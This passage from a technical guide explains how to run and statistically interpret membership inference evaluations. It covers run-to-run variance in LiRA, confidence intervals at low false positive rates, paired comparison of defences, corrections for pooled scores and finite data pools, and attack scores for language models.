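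Agreement was much rarer at low FPRs. On CIFAR-10, single instances of the four strongest attacks flagged 30 to 150 of the 15,000 members at 0.1% FPR, but most attacks found fewer than ten members consistently. At 1% FPR, the number found consistently was still below 50. Several instances of difficulty calibration, Attack R or loss trajectory together found about five times as many members as one instance did.

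A single instance of an attack can give a reasonable estimate of how many members the attack finds but a poor list of which ones, because the total can stay steady while the members found change from one instance to the next. Anyone who plans to remove or protect the flagged records needs an accurate list, so one instance is not enough.

Rebuilding an attack six times against the same target model does not show how much the target itself varies. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on four different divisions of the data, and the target models differed considerably. On CIFAR-100, their main network's accuracy was 87.0% ± 16.3 percentage points on its training data and 49.6% ± 4.8 points on test data. If training accuracy rose by 16 points and test accuracy stayed the same, the gap attack's accuracy would rise by 8 points.

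### Twelve complete runs of LiRA

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues retrained the targets as well. They ran LiRA 12 times on CIFAR-10 with identical settings but different seeds, using models trained to limit overfitting. Each run trained 256 models on random halves of the same 50,000 pictures, and each model served as the target once. A picture counted as vulnerable in a run if the attack flagged it as a member for at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

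They also ranked the pictures without a threshold. For each picture, they took the median log-likelihood ratio in the models trained with it and subtracted the median in the models trained without it. The table compares the pictures flagged at two FPRs with the pictures at the top of this ranking. The figures for two runs are averages over all pairs of runs.

| Pictures selected in each run | In both of two runs | In either of two runs | In all 12 runs | In any of 12 runs | Jaccard index, 12 runs |
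|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.001% FPR | 954 | 2,142 | 367 | 4,833 | 0.08 |
| Flagged at 0.1% FPR | 4,239 | 8,454 | 2,748 | 18,132 | 0.15 |
| Top 1% of the ranking (500) | 330 | 670 | 134 | 1,153 | 0.12 |
| Top 10% of the ranking (5,000) | 4,157 | 5,843 | 2,633 | 7,851 | 0.34 |

At a false positive rate of 0.001%, any two runs agreed on nearly half of the pictures that either had flagged, but all 12 agreed on only 8%. Adding four runs with changes to the training settings, the network or the use of pretraining reduced agreement across all 16 to 2.5%.

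The counting rule explains part of this. One model out of 128 is enough to put a picture on the list, so the list keeps growing as more models train. Suppose a picture leaves no trace in any model and the attack flags it 0.1% of the time. Its chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 12%

in one run and 79% over 12 runs. The 18,132 pictures flagged at 0.1% FPR make up more than a third of the dataset, but this is not a count of exposed pictures.

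A stricter rule did not solve the problem. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also looked for pictures that the attack detected in at least 64 of the 128 models trained on them and never flagged in the 128 models trained without them. About 120 pictures passed in a typical run, but none passed in all 12. Requiring no false alarms is so strict that a picture with a true FPR of 0.1% would meet the requirement in all 12 runs only 21% of the time, even if the attack always detected it as a member. Adding up each picture's detections and false alarms over all the runs would preserve more information than checking whether it passed every time.

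The rankings were steadier, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.835 between runs (1 means two rankings are identical, and about 0 means they are unrelated). Even so, the top 1%, or 500 pictures, changed considerably. Two runs shared 330 of their top 500 on average, and 1,153 different pictures appeared in the top 500 at least once over all 12 runs, 131% more than a single run selects.

Of the pictures that dropped out of a run's top 1%, about 70% were still in its top 3%, and about 90% were in its top 6%. An evaluator who wants to test the most exposed 1% of records can therefore find many more of them by taking the top 5% from one run, or by averaging the scores over several runs.

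Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records than at picking out a small vulnerable group in a single run. The comparison somewhat favours the ranking, because its score is based on medians over 128 models, while a single model can add a picture to the flagged set. An outsider who attacks one released model has no such medians for the target. Jebreel and colleagues also point out that disagreement between runs does not make a particular released model safe. A person whom the attack exposes in that model is still exposed, even if the attack misses them in the other 255.

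Language models show similar instability. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) trained 128 models on different random splits of about 16.8 million records, so that about 64 models had trained on each record. Whether the attack detected a record often depended on which model it targeted. Some variation is unavoidable in a yes-or-no result, and it is largest when the attack detects a record in half of the models. Still, many records are exposed in some models and safe in others, and testing a single model cannot show which records these are.

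### Three training seeds

Changing only the target's training seed can affect the results far more than changing the test records. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, on clinical notes three times, changing the seed but keeping the same members, non-members, training settings and reference model. They then ran five attacks on each version.

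Their own attack, HT-MIA, takes the tokens that are hardest for the fine-tuned model to predict and counts how often that model gives them a higher probability than the original model did. The Ratio attack compares the two models' likelihoods for the whole text. Of the other three attacks, one uses the loss alone, one adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses, and one measures how the loss changes when the text is in lower case.

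| Attack | AUC, seed 42 | AUC, seed 7 | AUC, seed 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HT-MIA | 0.884 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| Ratio | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| Loss | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| Compression (Zlib) | 0.784 | 0.715 | 0.716 |
| Lower case | 0.733 | 0.662 | 0.663 |

For HT-MIA with seed 42, bootstrap resampling of the test records gave the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.002, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.881 to 0.888. The other two seeds gave AUCs almost 0.06 lower, nearly 30 standard deviations away. The bootstrap correctly measured how much that one model's AUC depended on the choice of test records, but it could not measure how much the AUC would change if the model were retrained.

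A developer might test an undefended model with seed 42 and a useless defence with seed 7, see HT-MIA's AUC fall from 0.884 to 0.828, and credit the defence for a difference caused by the seed. A much larger fall is harder to attribute to the seed. When Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same notes with DP-SGD, HT-MIA's AUC fell to 0.500.

All five attacks became weaker together, so their order never changed. HT-MIA's AUC lead over Ratio stayed between 0.016 and 0.021. Across the seeds, HT-MIA's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.033, while its lead had one of only 0.002. Comparing two attacks on the same models removes most of the variation that the models cause, and the same idea helps when comparing defences.

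Three seeds are too few to show whether seed 42 was unusual or such differences are common. The members were also the same each time, so full trials might vary even more.

### How many guesses a low FPR needs

At a low FPR, there are very few false positives to count. With 1,000 non-members, an attack with a true FPR of 0.1% makes one false positive on average and has a 37% chance of making none.

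Suppose an evaluator fixes the threshold in advance and sees no false positives among 1,000 non-members. The true FPR could still be well above zero. If it were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the upper 95% limit is about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of non-members. If the same attack flags ten of 1,000 members, "ten members and no false alarms" sounds like perfect precision. But the results are also compatible with an attack that flags members only about three times as often as non-members.

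The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks in larger tests, assuming that the guesses are independent and that the evaluator sees exactly the expected number of false positives.

| Non-member guesses | False positives | 95% interval for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 16,000 | 16 | 0.06% to 0.16% |
| 25,000 | 25 | 0.06% to 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

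At an FPR of 0.001%, the evaluator would need a million guesses about non-members to expect ten false positives. Few evaluations have enough data for precise estimates at that level.

Aerni and colleagues' canary method pools the scores of 64 models and allows 16 false positives among 16,000 non-member guesses, but these guesses are not independent. Each canary is a non-member in 32 models, so a single canary that always scores like a member could produce 32 false positives, twice the number allowed. One oddly trained model could also produce false positives on many canaries.

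Jälkö and colleagues show that a single threshold for pooled scores does not give every record the same FPR. A pooled FPR of 0.1% may combine many records that never cause false alarms with a few that often do. They warn that this variation can change which defence looks more private.

Statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how much such links reduce the information in a sample. If n guesses come in groups of m, and two guesses in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

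n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent guesses. Each of the 64 models has about 250 non-member canaries. Suppose the correlation within a model is just 0.01, so that a false alarm on one canary raises the chance of a false alarm on another from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The 16,000 guesses are then worth about 4,600 independent ones. Links between the scores of the same canary in different models would reduce the number further.

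An evaluator can allow for some of this by resampling whole models, each with all its scores, instead of individual guesses. Resampling whole canaries in the same way shows whether a few canaries dominate the result. But the 64 models still share most of their training data and serve as each other's shadow models, so neither kind of resampling replaces a second trial.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues measured how much variation a single run can miss. For each model, they found the LiRA threshold that gave a 0.1% FPR, then calculated the typical distance of these thresholds from their median. This distance was 7.5% of the median among the 256 models in one run and 12.0% across all 12 runs. At 0.001% FPR, the figures were 26.6% and 39.5%. A set of 256 models from one run therefore shows less variation than models from separate runs, however many guesses it contains.

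### How many trials to run

The evaluator should reduce each trial to one figure, such as the TPR at 0.1% FPR, and calculate the interval from those figures. With n trials, a mean of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval is

x̄ ± t · s / √n,

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It allows for the fact that a few trials give only a rough estimate of s.

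| Trials | t | Margin on each side of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 standard deviations |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.5 standard deviations |

Five trials are a sensible minimum. Going from three trials to five halves the margin of error, and halving it again takes more than ten trials. With two trials, the confidence interval is usually too wide to be useful, so the evaluator should report both figures instead.

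Published results can help in choosing the number of trials. In one set of 256 CIFAR-10 models trained to limit overfitting, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found an average TPR of 2.7% at 0.1% FPR, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between target models. If full trials with one target each varied by the same amount, five trials would give a margin of about 0.85 points and ten would give about 0.5. At 0.001% FPR, the average TPR was 0.25% and the standard deviation was 0.20 points, so five trials would give an interval from about zero to 0.5%. The real margins are probably wider, because the 256 models came from a single run.

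Compute often limits how many trials an evaluator can run. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train 256 models, or roughly seven minutes for each. At that speed, five trials of 64 models take about 37 hours for one defence and 75 hours for two. Using all 320 models in a single trial would take the same compute and give a stronger attack, but no estimate of how much the results vary between trials. LiRA needs about 64 shadow models to work well, so the evaluator should not use many fewer per trial to fit in more trials.

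If even five full trials require too much compute, the evaluator can train five new targets and attack them all with the same shadow models. This measures variation from the targets but not from the attack. An unrepresentative set of shadow models would shift all five results in the same direction, so the evaluator should report which parts were kept fixed.

### Comparing two defences

A fair comparison gives both defences the same luck wherever possible:

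1. Before running anything, choose the headline measure, the number of trials and a rule for when a training run counts as failed.
2. For each trial, draw a new data split, new canaries if the evaluation uses them, and new splits for the shadow models. Use the same ones for both defences.
3. Train both defences' target and shadow models with new seeds, and record every seed. Separate seeds for the split, the target, the shadow models and the attack make it possible to change one later while keeping the others fixed.
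4. Run the same general attacks on both defences, along with the attack built for each.
5. Subtract one defence's result from the other's in each trial, and calculate the interval from these differences.

Using the same splits for both defences matters because some splits contain more exposed records than others. If a trial's canaries include many unusual pictures, leakage will probably rise for both defences, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that shared effect.

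The table gives an invented example. It shows the TPR at 0.1% FPR for two defences over five trials.

| Trial | Defence A | Defence B | B minus A (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.6% | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.5 |
| Mean | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 |

Someone who ran only the first trial would report that B leaks 45% more than A. Someone who ran only the third would report that B leaks slightly less. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.51 points, so the 95% interval is

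0.5 ± 2.78 × 0.51 / √5 = 0.5 ± 0.63,

or from −0.13 to 1.13 points. It includes zero, so these trials do not separate the two defences. B leaked more in four trials out of five, but if the defences were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen 38% of the time.

If the evaluator had treated the columns as unrelated, the interval would have been −0.74 to 1.74 points, about twice as wide. The paired interval is more informative, even though it includes zero, because it shows that A is unlikely to leak much more than B. B could still leak over a point more than A. An evaluator who had to choose could reasonably prefer A if the two were equally accurate, but should not report that A is more private.

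The calculation assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and five values are too few to confirm this. The evaluator should therefore publish every trial's result along with the interval.

### When trials disagree

When one trial gives a very different result, the evaluator should first check the models' training and test accuracy. A model that failed to train properly may leak little because it learned little. If a model meets the failure rule chosen in advance, the evaluator reruns the trial for both defences and reports the rerun. The evaluator should never discard a trial only because its TPR is surprising.

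The next check is whether a few records or models produced the difference. If most of the false positives come from one canary, the threshold for all the others depends on it. Recalculating without that canary shows how much it affects the result, but the report should still include the original figure.

If the difference remains unexplained, more trials may show whether it is real. In the example, if the true difference were 0.5 points and the standard deviation stayed at 0.51, about 11 trials would give an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. The evaluator should choose the new total number of trials before continuing and include every trial in the final calculation. Adding trials one at a time and stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero would raise the chance of a false finding well above 5%.

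Sometimes the variation is a real property of the defence. Suppose an attack on a defence has a TPR of 1% in four trials and 9% in the fifth. The average of 2.6% matches none of the five models and understates the risk to the people whose records trained the fifth. The evaluator should report the highest result next to the average and look for what made that model different. They should then test the model the developer plans to release, rebuilding the attack against it several times.

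## Checking that the evaluation does not overstate leakage

Repeating an evaluation shows how much luck affects the result, but a flaw in the design can inflate the measured leakage in every trial. Jebreel and Sánchez argue that evaluators usually introduce such flaws by attacking models that are overconfident about their training data, setting thresholds using the target's own membership labels, and assuming that half of the records under attack are members. All three choices make an attack look more dangerous than it would be if an outsider carried it out.

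Overstating leakage can lead developers to give up accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues warn that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, particularly for diagnosing rare diseases.

### Overconfident target models

A model can be far too confident about its training data even when its training and test accuracy are close. Jebreel and Sánchez trained CIFAR-10 models with the settings from the original LiRA experiments. The models labelled 99.9% of training pictures and 93.6% of test pictures correctly, but their average loss was 71 times as high on the test pictures. This loss ratio matters because LiRA uses the model's confidence, not just its predicted label.

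They then trained models with stronger versions of the usual measures against overfitting. They rotated the training pictures, changed their colours and pasted patches of one picture into another. They also switched off a tenth of the network's units at random during training and doubled the penalty on large weights. A third set of models added transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it on the new data. They attacked 256 models of each kind with LiRA.

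| Data and training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, anti-overfitting measures | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning added | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, anti-overfitting measures | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer learning added | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
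| Purchase-100, baseline | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, anti-overfitting measures | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the anti-overfitting measures cut measured leakage by almost three-quarters and slightly improved accuracy. The reduction is a little smaller if the evaluator picks the best version of LiRA for each model. When LiRA used one variance estimate for all records, its true positive rate was 3.5% with the anti-overfitting measures and 0.8% with transfer learning.

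The transfer learning models also used a different network, EfficientNet-V2, but a pretrained ResNet-18 resisted LiRA about as well, so pretraining probably explains more of the improvement than changing the network does.

A new defence should therefore have to beat both the DP-SGD baseline and a well-regularised model of the same accuracy. In Aerni and colleagues' tests on ordinary pictures, HAMP and RelaxLoss had TPRs of 2.1% and 2.2%, with test accuracy between 88% and 89%. Models with only anti-overfitting measures leaked about as much and were more than five percentage points more accurate. The comparison is not entirely fair because the networks and training set sizes differed, but it suggests that a defence can look better than it is when the baseline has only default regularisation. A transfer learning baseline is fair only if the developer could have used the same public data.

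These averages don't show that regularisation protects everyone. In a typical run, LiRA reliably detected roughly 120 pictures, without false alarms, even though the models had been trained with the anti-overfitting measures. Jebreel and Sánchez did not test canaries, so it is unclear how well the measures would protect a mislabelled picture.

The same caution applies to *SoK*, which compared common training techniques on models that generalise well. It found that attack success depended more on the gap between training and test accuracy than on the technique. The attacker did no better even with leaked membership labels for much of the training data. But *SoK* measured success by accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, and that accuracy barely changes when an attack exposes only a few people.

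Across 41 training configurations, models with a higher loss ratio generally leaked more to LiRA. The ratio takes seconds to calculate and is a useful warning, but it can't replace an attack. In the table, the Purchase-100 baseline has a lower ratio than the regularised CIFAR-10 models but a higher TPR. A low ratio can also mean the model has learned too little. A defence such as RelaxLoss raises the training loss by design, so the ratio could be low while individual records remain exposed.

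### How common members are

Most evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members, but real attackers often face far more non-members, which lowers an attack's precision. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an epidemic, where the training data might cover patients admitted to a hospital with symptoms, while the non-members are everyone else in the city.

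If π is the share of candidates who are members, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

The table applies this formula to the regularised CIFAR-10 models, using a TPR of 2.72% and an FPR of 0.1% and assuming that an attacker tests a million candidates.

| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 13,600 | 500 | 96% |
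| 1 in 10 | 2,720 | 900 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 272 | 990 | 22% |

The attack and the model are the same in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds of membership by TPR / FPR, which is about 27 here. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to about 27:99. The resulting precision of 22% is too low to support an accusation, but it gives the attacker a list on which members are 22 times as common as in the city. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that such a list may provide targets for further investigation.

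The right membership rate π depends on the attacker. It might be below 1% for someone screening a whole city and near 50% for an insurer who knows that a client attended one of two clinics. An evaluator should therefore report the precision for several values of π, or justify the one they choose.

An attack with low average precision can also identify some people reliably. For the most exposed CIFAR-10 picture in Aerni and colleagues' study, the attack had a TPR of 99.9% at 0.1% FPR. Even if that picture had only a 1% prior chance of being a member, the attack would be right 91% of the time when it flagged the picture as one.

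Attackers can also respond to a low membership rate by setting a stricter threshold. Jayaraman and colleagues built an attack called Morgan, which combines a record's loss with Merlin's test of how often random noise raises the loss. On an expanded set of shopping records, Morgan's best average precision was 98.0% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 97.5% with ten non-members for every member. With a fixed threshold, precision would have fallen from 98.0% to about 83%. The actual drop was probably smaller because Morgan chooses its thresholds to maximise precision.

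That result came from overfitted models, which were right on all their training records but only 71% of test records. Precision also varied by four or five points between the five runs. Still, the result shows that a low membership rate does not by itself make an attack unreliable, though the attacker may have to accept finding fewer people.

The formula also turns a differential privacy guarantee into an upper limit on precision. With ε = 5, δ = 10⁻⁵, an FPR of 1% and a hundred non-members for every member, precision cannot exceed about 50%, even though the guarantee allows a TPR of up to 99%, which on its own would suggest almost no protection.

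### Thresholds set without the target's labels

An outsider has to set the threshold on other models and hope it transfers. Jebreel and Sánchez also tested median thresholds from the other 255 models at a target FPR of 0.1%. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with precision averaged over the 256 targets.

| Training | Variance in LiRA | Average FPR | Precision, 1 in 2 members | Precision, 1 in 10 | Precision, 1 in 100 |
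|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Per record | 0.101% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Anti-overfitting | Per record | 0.189% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Anti-overfitting | Shared | 0.103% | 97.0% | 79.2% | 26.6% |
| Transfer learning added | Per record | 0.112% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |
| Transfer learning added | Shared | 0.101% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 7.9% |

Thresholds transferred almost perfectly between the baseline models. Between the regularised models, the average FPR was nearly twice the target when LiRA estimated a separate variance for each record. But the standard deviation was 0.87 percentage points, more than four times the average. A single target model with an FPR of about 14% could produce that spread, so the threshold may have worked well on most models.

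Sharing one variance estimate largely solved the problem, as it did at the stricter FPR of 0.001%. The standard deviation with the shared estimate was only 0.03 points, so a careful attacker would use that version. An attacker who used the less stable version could not know whether their one target was among the exceptions.

Averaging precision over targets makes those exceptions look less serious. Suppose an attacker ran the less stable version on all 256 regularised models, and one candidate in ten were a member. The average precision per model would be 73%, but only 62% of all flags would be correct. An evaluator should report the FPR that the transferred threshold actually produced and how much it varied between targets.

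At an FPR of 0.1%, the membership rate affects precision much more than the threshold does. If the FPR were exactly 0.1% and one candidate in ten were a member, precision on the regularised models would be 75%, close to the 73% in the table. Thresholds are a bigger problem at a target FPR of 0.001%, where the same version of LiRA had an actual FPR 33 times the target.

### Reliability across published attacks

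Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 well-known attacks across 61 attack-dataset pairs to see how often attacks meet realistic conditions. They called an attack reliable if its precision would be at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member. Only 16 of the 61 pairs met this standard.

That count understates what the best attacks can do. About ten of the pairs lacked the figures needed to judge them, and many of the failures came from older attacks designed for high average accuracy. LiRA met the standard on four of its five datasets, and RMIA met it on all five. A real attacker would choose one of these two rather than a random method from the literature.

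Some of the 16 successes are also weak. Watson and colleagues' attack passed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100% precision, but it found only about three members on each, and it found one on a set of hepatitis records. With so few detections, having no false alarms is poor evidence that precision would stay near 100% on new records.

More worryingly, only 37 of the review's pairs came with enough information to check the target model for overfitting, and in 27 of them training accuracy was more than ten points above test accuracy. Just seven of the 37 had both a smaller gap and a test accuracy within 5% of the best published result. Many published TPRs were therefore measured on models too overfitted or inaccurate to deploy.

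None of the 61 pairs met all the review's conditions, which included a limit on computation. The review rates computation as high for any attack that needs two or more extra models. That much computation may deter a casual attacker, but it doesn't matter to an evaluator who has the resources for it.

Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership inference cannot reveal a person's private attributes with certainty. Unless the training data covers a whole population, someone outside it may share everything the attacker knows about the person. If it covers the whole population, everyone is already known to be a member. This argument is strongest when the attacker knows only a few facts about the person, such as age and postcode. It is weaker when the attacker has the person's exact X-ray and everyone in the training data has the same disease, because membership then reveals the diagnosis.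 They accept that revealing membership in such a dataset can itself violate privacy.

### Training sets drawn from one pool

The objections so far concern which models and attackers are realistic. Jälkö and colleagues found two statistical faults that can mislead evaluators even when they agree on the models and attackers.

The first bias comes from drawing training sets from a finite pool. When each model trains on N records from the same pool of N₊, the variance of a record's scores is only about f = 1 − N/N₊ times what fresh samples would give, so leakage looks too high. If the true AUC for a record is Φ(z), the evaluator measures Φ(z/√f). With z = 1 and models trained on half the pool, a true AUC of Φ(1) = 0.84 appears as Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

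Dividing each estimated variance by f corrects the bell curves, but an evaluator who measures the TPR or AUC from the attacked models' scores must correct those scores too, because they also vary too little. Each score S becomes

μ + (S − μ) / √f,

where μ is the record's average score in models trained with it, if the record is a member, or without it, if it is not. An attacker could not do this, because it requires the membership labels. It only corrects the evaluation.

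Dividing by f, the simple correction, can overcorrect because randomness in training does not depend on the pool. The more careful correction separates the two sources of variation:

observed variance = f · (variance from data) + (variance from training).

Suppose a record's scores have a variance of 0.95 when f is 0.9 and 0.75 when f is 0.5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4 × (variance from data) = 0.2, so the data contributes 0.5 and training contributes the other 0.5. The true variance is 1.0. If the average scores with and without the record differ by 1.41, the three methods give these AUCs at f = 0.5:

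| Method | Variance used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Simple correction | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| Separating the two sources | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Jälkö and colleagues tested the corrections on 100 records from each of two datasets, the Adult census records and PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images. They kept the training sets at 1,000 records and varied the pool size so that N/N₊ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. As a reference, they trained other models on draws from the much larger full dataset. Without a correction, the average AUC was too high, and the error grew with N/N₊. Both corrections came close to the reference on PatchCamelyon. On Adult, the simple correction could overshoot, and separating the two sources usually gave a closer result.

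They recommend using at least the simple correction in every evaluation with shadow models, but it doesn't suit the canary design that keeps 49,500 pictures in every training set. Each model there trains on about 49,750 of 50,000 pictures, so f is 0.005 and the correction would multiply the variance by 200. That would remove nearly all the measured leakage, even though Aerni and colleagues found that sharing the other pictures raised the TPR only slightly.

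The correction also assumes an attacker who knows the population but not the other training records. A differential privacy audit holds the rest of the dataset fixed, as the definition of differential privacy does, so there is no missing variation to correct for.

### One threshold for many records

The second fault is that applying one threshold to pooled scores gives different records different FPRs. Jälkö and colleagues proved that the pooled FPR is the average of the per-record FPRs, and likewise for the TPR.

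Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 records on many models, and each record is in the training data of half the models. For 100 exposed records, training on the record raises its score by three standard deviations. For the other 900, training has no effect on the score, so their likelihood ratio is always 1 and a strict threshold never flags them. All the false positives therefore come from the exposed records. The table compares this result with the result when every record has the same false positive rate (FPR).

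| | One threshold for pooled likelihood ratios | Same FPR for every record |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, 100 exposed records | 10% | 1% |
| FPR, other 900 records | 0% | 1% |
| TPR, 100 exposed records | 96% | 75% |
| TPR, other 900 records | 0% | 1% |
| Average FPR | 1% | 1% |
| Average TPR | 9.6% | 8.4% |

The attack wrongly flags an exposed record in one out of ten models trained without that record. The pooled result makes it look as if the attack detects exposed records 96% of the time with only a 1% risk of a false alarm.

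To correct this, the evaluator replaces each score S with

(S − μ_out) / σ_out,

where μ_out and σ_out are the mean and standard deviation of that record's scores in models trained without it. If training on the record lowers its score, the evaluator also reverses the sign. Every record's non-member scores then follow the same bell curve, so one threshold gives every record about the same FPR.

Jälkö and colleagues measured the effect at a 1% FPR on Adult and CIFAR-10, using pretrained models. They used 4,096 models to calculate each record's TPR, then averaged the TPRs. Plain pooling gave a higher figure than this average, while the corrected scores came close to it with only 64 models. Also correcting for the finite pool lowered the estimates further.

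The method assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which matters more at 0.1% FPR because the threshold is further out in the tail. The result is still an average, so it cannot replace a test of the most exposed records.

Plain pooling suits an attacker who cares only about the total number of false alarms, because the single threshold allows more of them on the records where accepting them helps the attack most. But it is a mistake to read the pooled FPR as each person's risk of a false accusation.

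### How much an auditor may assume

Privacy auditors accused of using attackers that are too strong can reasonably reply that differential privacy promises to limit every attacker, so a test of that promise can use any attacker it covers. As *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains, an attack whose TPR and FPR break the bound disproves the claimed ε and δ. This holds even if no real attacker could have run the attack.

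*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) studies attackers who watch a model through successive updates. Its attacker is also the auditor, who is either the model's owner or someone the owner allows to insert data. The attacker therefore knows at which stage the target record may have entered the training data. An outsider would often lack that information, although a subscription date might reveal it.

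Giving the attacker extra knowledge makes it stronger but does not excuse statistical errors, which make the result wrong for any attacker. The same audit uses separate runs to choose its candidate thresholds, calculates a confidence interval at each one, and corrects for having tried several.

Empirical defences are meant to protect only against realistic attacks, which is why Aerni and colleagues avoided adversarial canaries. Within those limits, the evaluator should still test the strongest attack on the most exposed records.

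Jebreel and Sánchez describe their LiRA results as a conservative upper bound on what a strong outsider could learn. The results are an upper bound only if no better attack exists, and LiRA missed much of the leakage from HAMP.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) notes that audits and limits on what particular attackers can achieve use much of the same mathematics but have different goals and interpretations. The table shows which choices suit an audit and which suit a claim about real attackers.

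| Choice | Auditing a defence | Estimating what an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | The version for release, compared with a well-regularised baseline | The same |
| Records | The most exposed records, or canaries | Records that a real attacker might hold |
| Threshold | May use the true labels, with enough non-members or separate models as a check | Set on shadow models, with the achieved FPR reported |
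| Other training data | The attacker may know all of it, if the report says so | The attacker knows only the population, so correct for the finite pool |
| Pooled scores | Corrected if the FPR is meant to apply to each record | Corrected for claims about individuals |
| Main result | TPR at a low FPR | Precision at stated membership rates, and the number of people found |

The main results differ because precision depends on the attacker's situation as well as on the model. A developer can't know what share of every future attacker's candidates will be members, so low precision when 1% of candidates are members is not a good reason to release a defence that exposes most of its canaries. A high TPR on canaries also doesn't justify telling the public that an outsider could identify most people in the training data.

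Memorisation can also harm people without any attack, even when an outside attacker would have low precision. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records shifts a model's predictions for that patient's future records, even after their health has changed. The model may be recognising the patient instead of the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

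## Building suites for language models, synthetic data and unlearning

Language models, synthetic data generators and unlearned models each need different attack signals, and unlearning also needs a different test of success. Most of the attacks described so far start from the probability an ordinary classifier gives to a record's correct label. A language model instead makes hundreds of predictions about a single text, and a synthetic data generator may release only a table of invented records. A model that has "unlearned" a record was once trained on it, so whether that record counts as a member no longer has a simple answer.

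### Signals in text

A language model divides text into tokens and predicts each one from those before it. Its loss on a text is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Jawad and colleagues set out the usual attack scores, arranged so that a higher score suggests membership. In the table, L is the loss in the target model and L_ref is the loss in a reference model that did not train on the records.

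| Attack | Score | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −L | Nothing |
| Ratio | −L / L_ref | Text that any model finds easy |
| Zlib | −L / (compressed size per character) | Repetitive text |
| Min-K++ | Average of (log p − μ) / σ over the least likely tokens | How uncertain the model is at each position |
| HT-MIA | Share of the least likely tokens to which the target gives a higher p than the reference does | Text that any model finds easy |

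For Min-K++, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities the model gives every token it could have predicted at that position.

Suppose two hospital notes both have a loss of 1.0. The first consists of stock phrases, with a reference loss of 1.1 and a compressed size of 0.3 bytes per character. The second is unusual, with a reference loss of 2.0 and a compressed size of 0.6 bytes per character. The loss attack cannot distinguish them. Ratio gives them scores of −0.91 and −0.50, and Zlib gives −3.3 and −1.7, so both attacks rate the unusual note as more likely to be a member.

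HT-MIA scores only the hard tokens because fine-tuning also improves a model's predictions on text it has not seen. In the clinical notes that Jawad and colleagues examined, fine-tuning raised the probability of about 91% of the hard tokens in members, but also of about 70% of those in non-members. In their test on GPT-2, scoring every token instead of the hardest 20% barely changed the AUC (0.685 against 0.692) but reduced the TPR at 1% FPR from 6.7% to 2.7%.

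### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models are much easier to test than pretrained ones. The developer usually has a fairly small dataset and can set part of it aside at random before training, so the evaluator knows which records are members. The original pretrained model makes a good reference because it is the same network before it saw the fine-tuning data. The evaluator often also has enough compute to repeat the fine-tuning and make shadow models.

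Pretraining datasets are enormous and often secret, and few evaluators can train even one more model of the same size. Membership is also harder to define, because a web page outside the training data may share long passages with pages in it.

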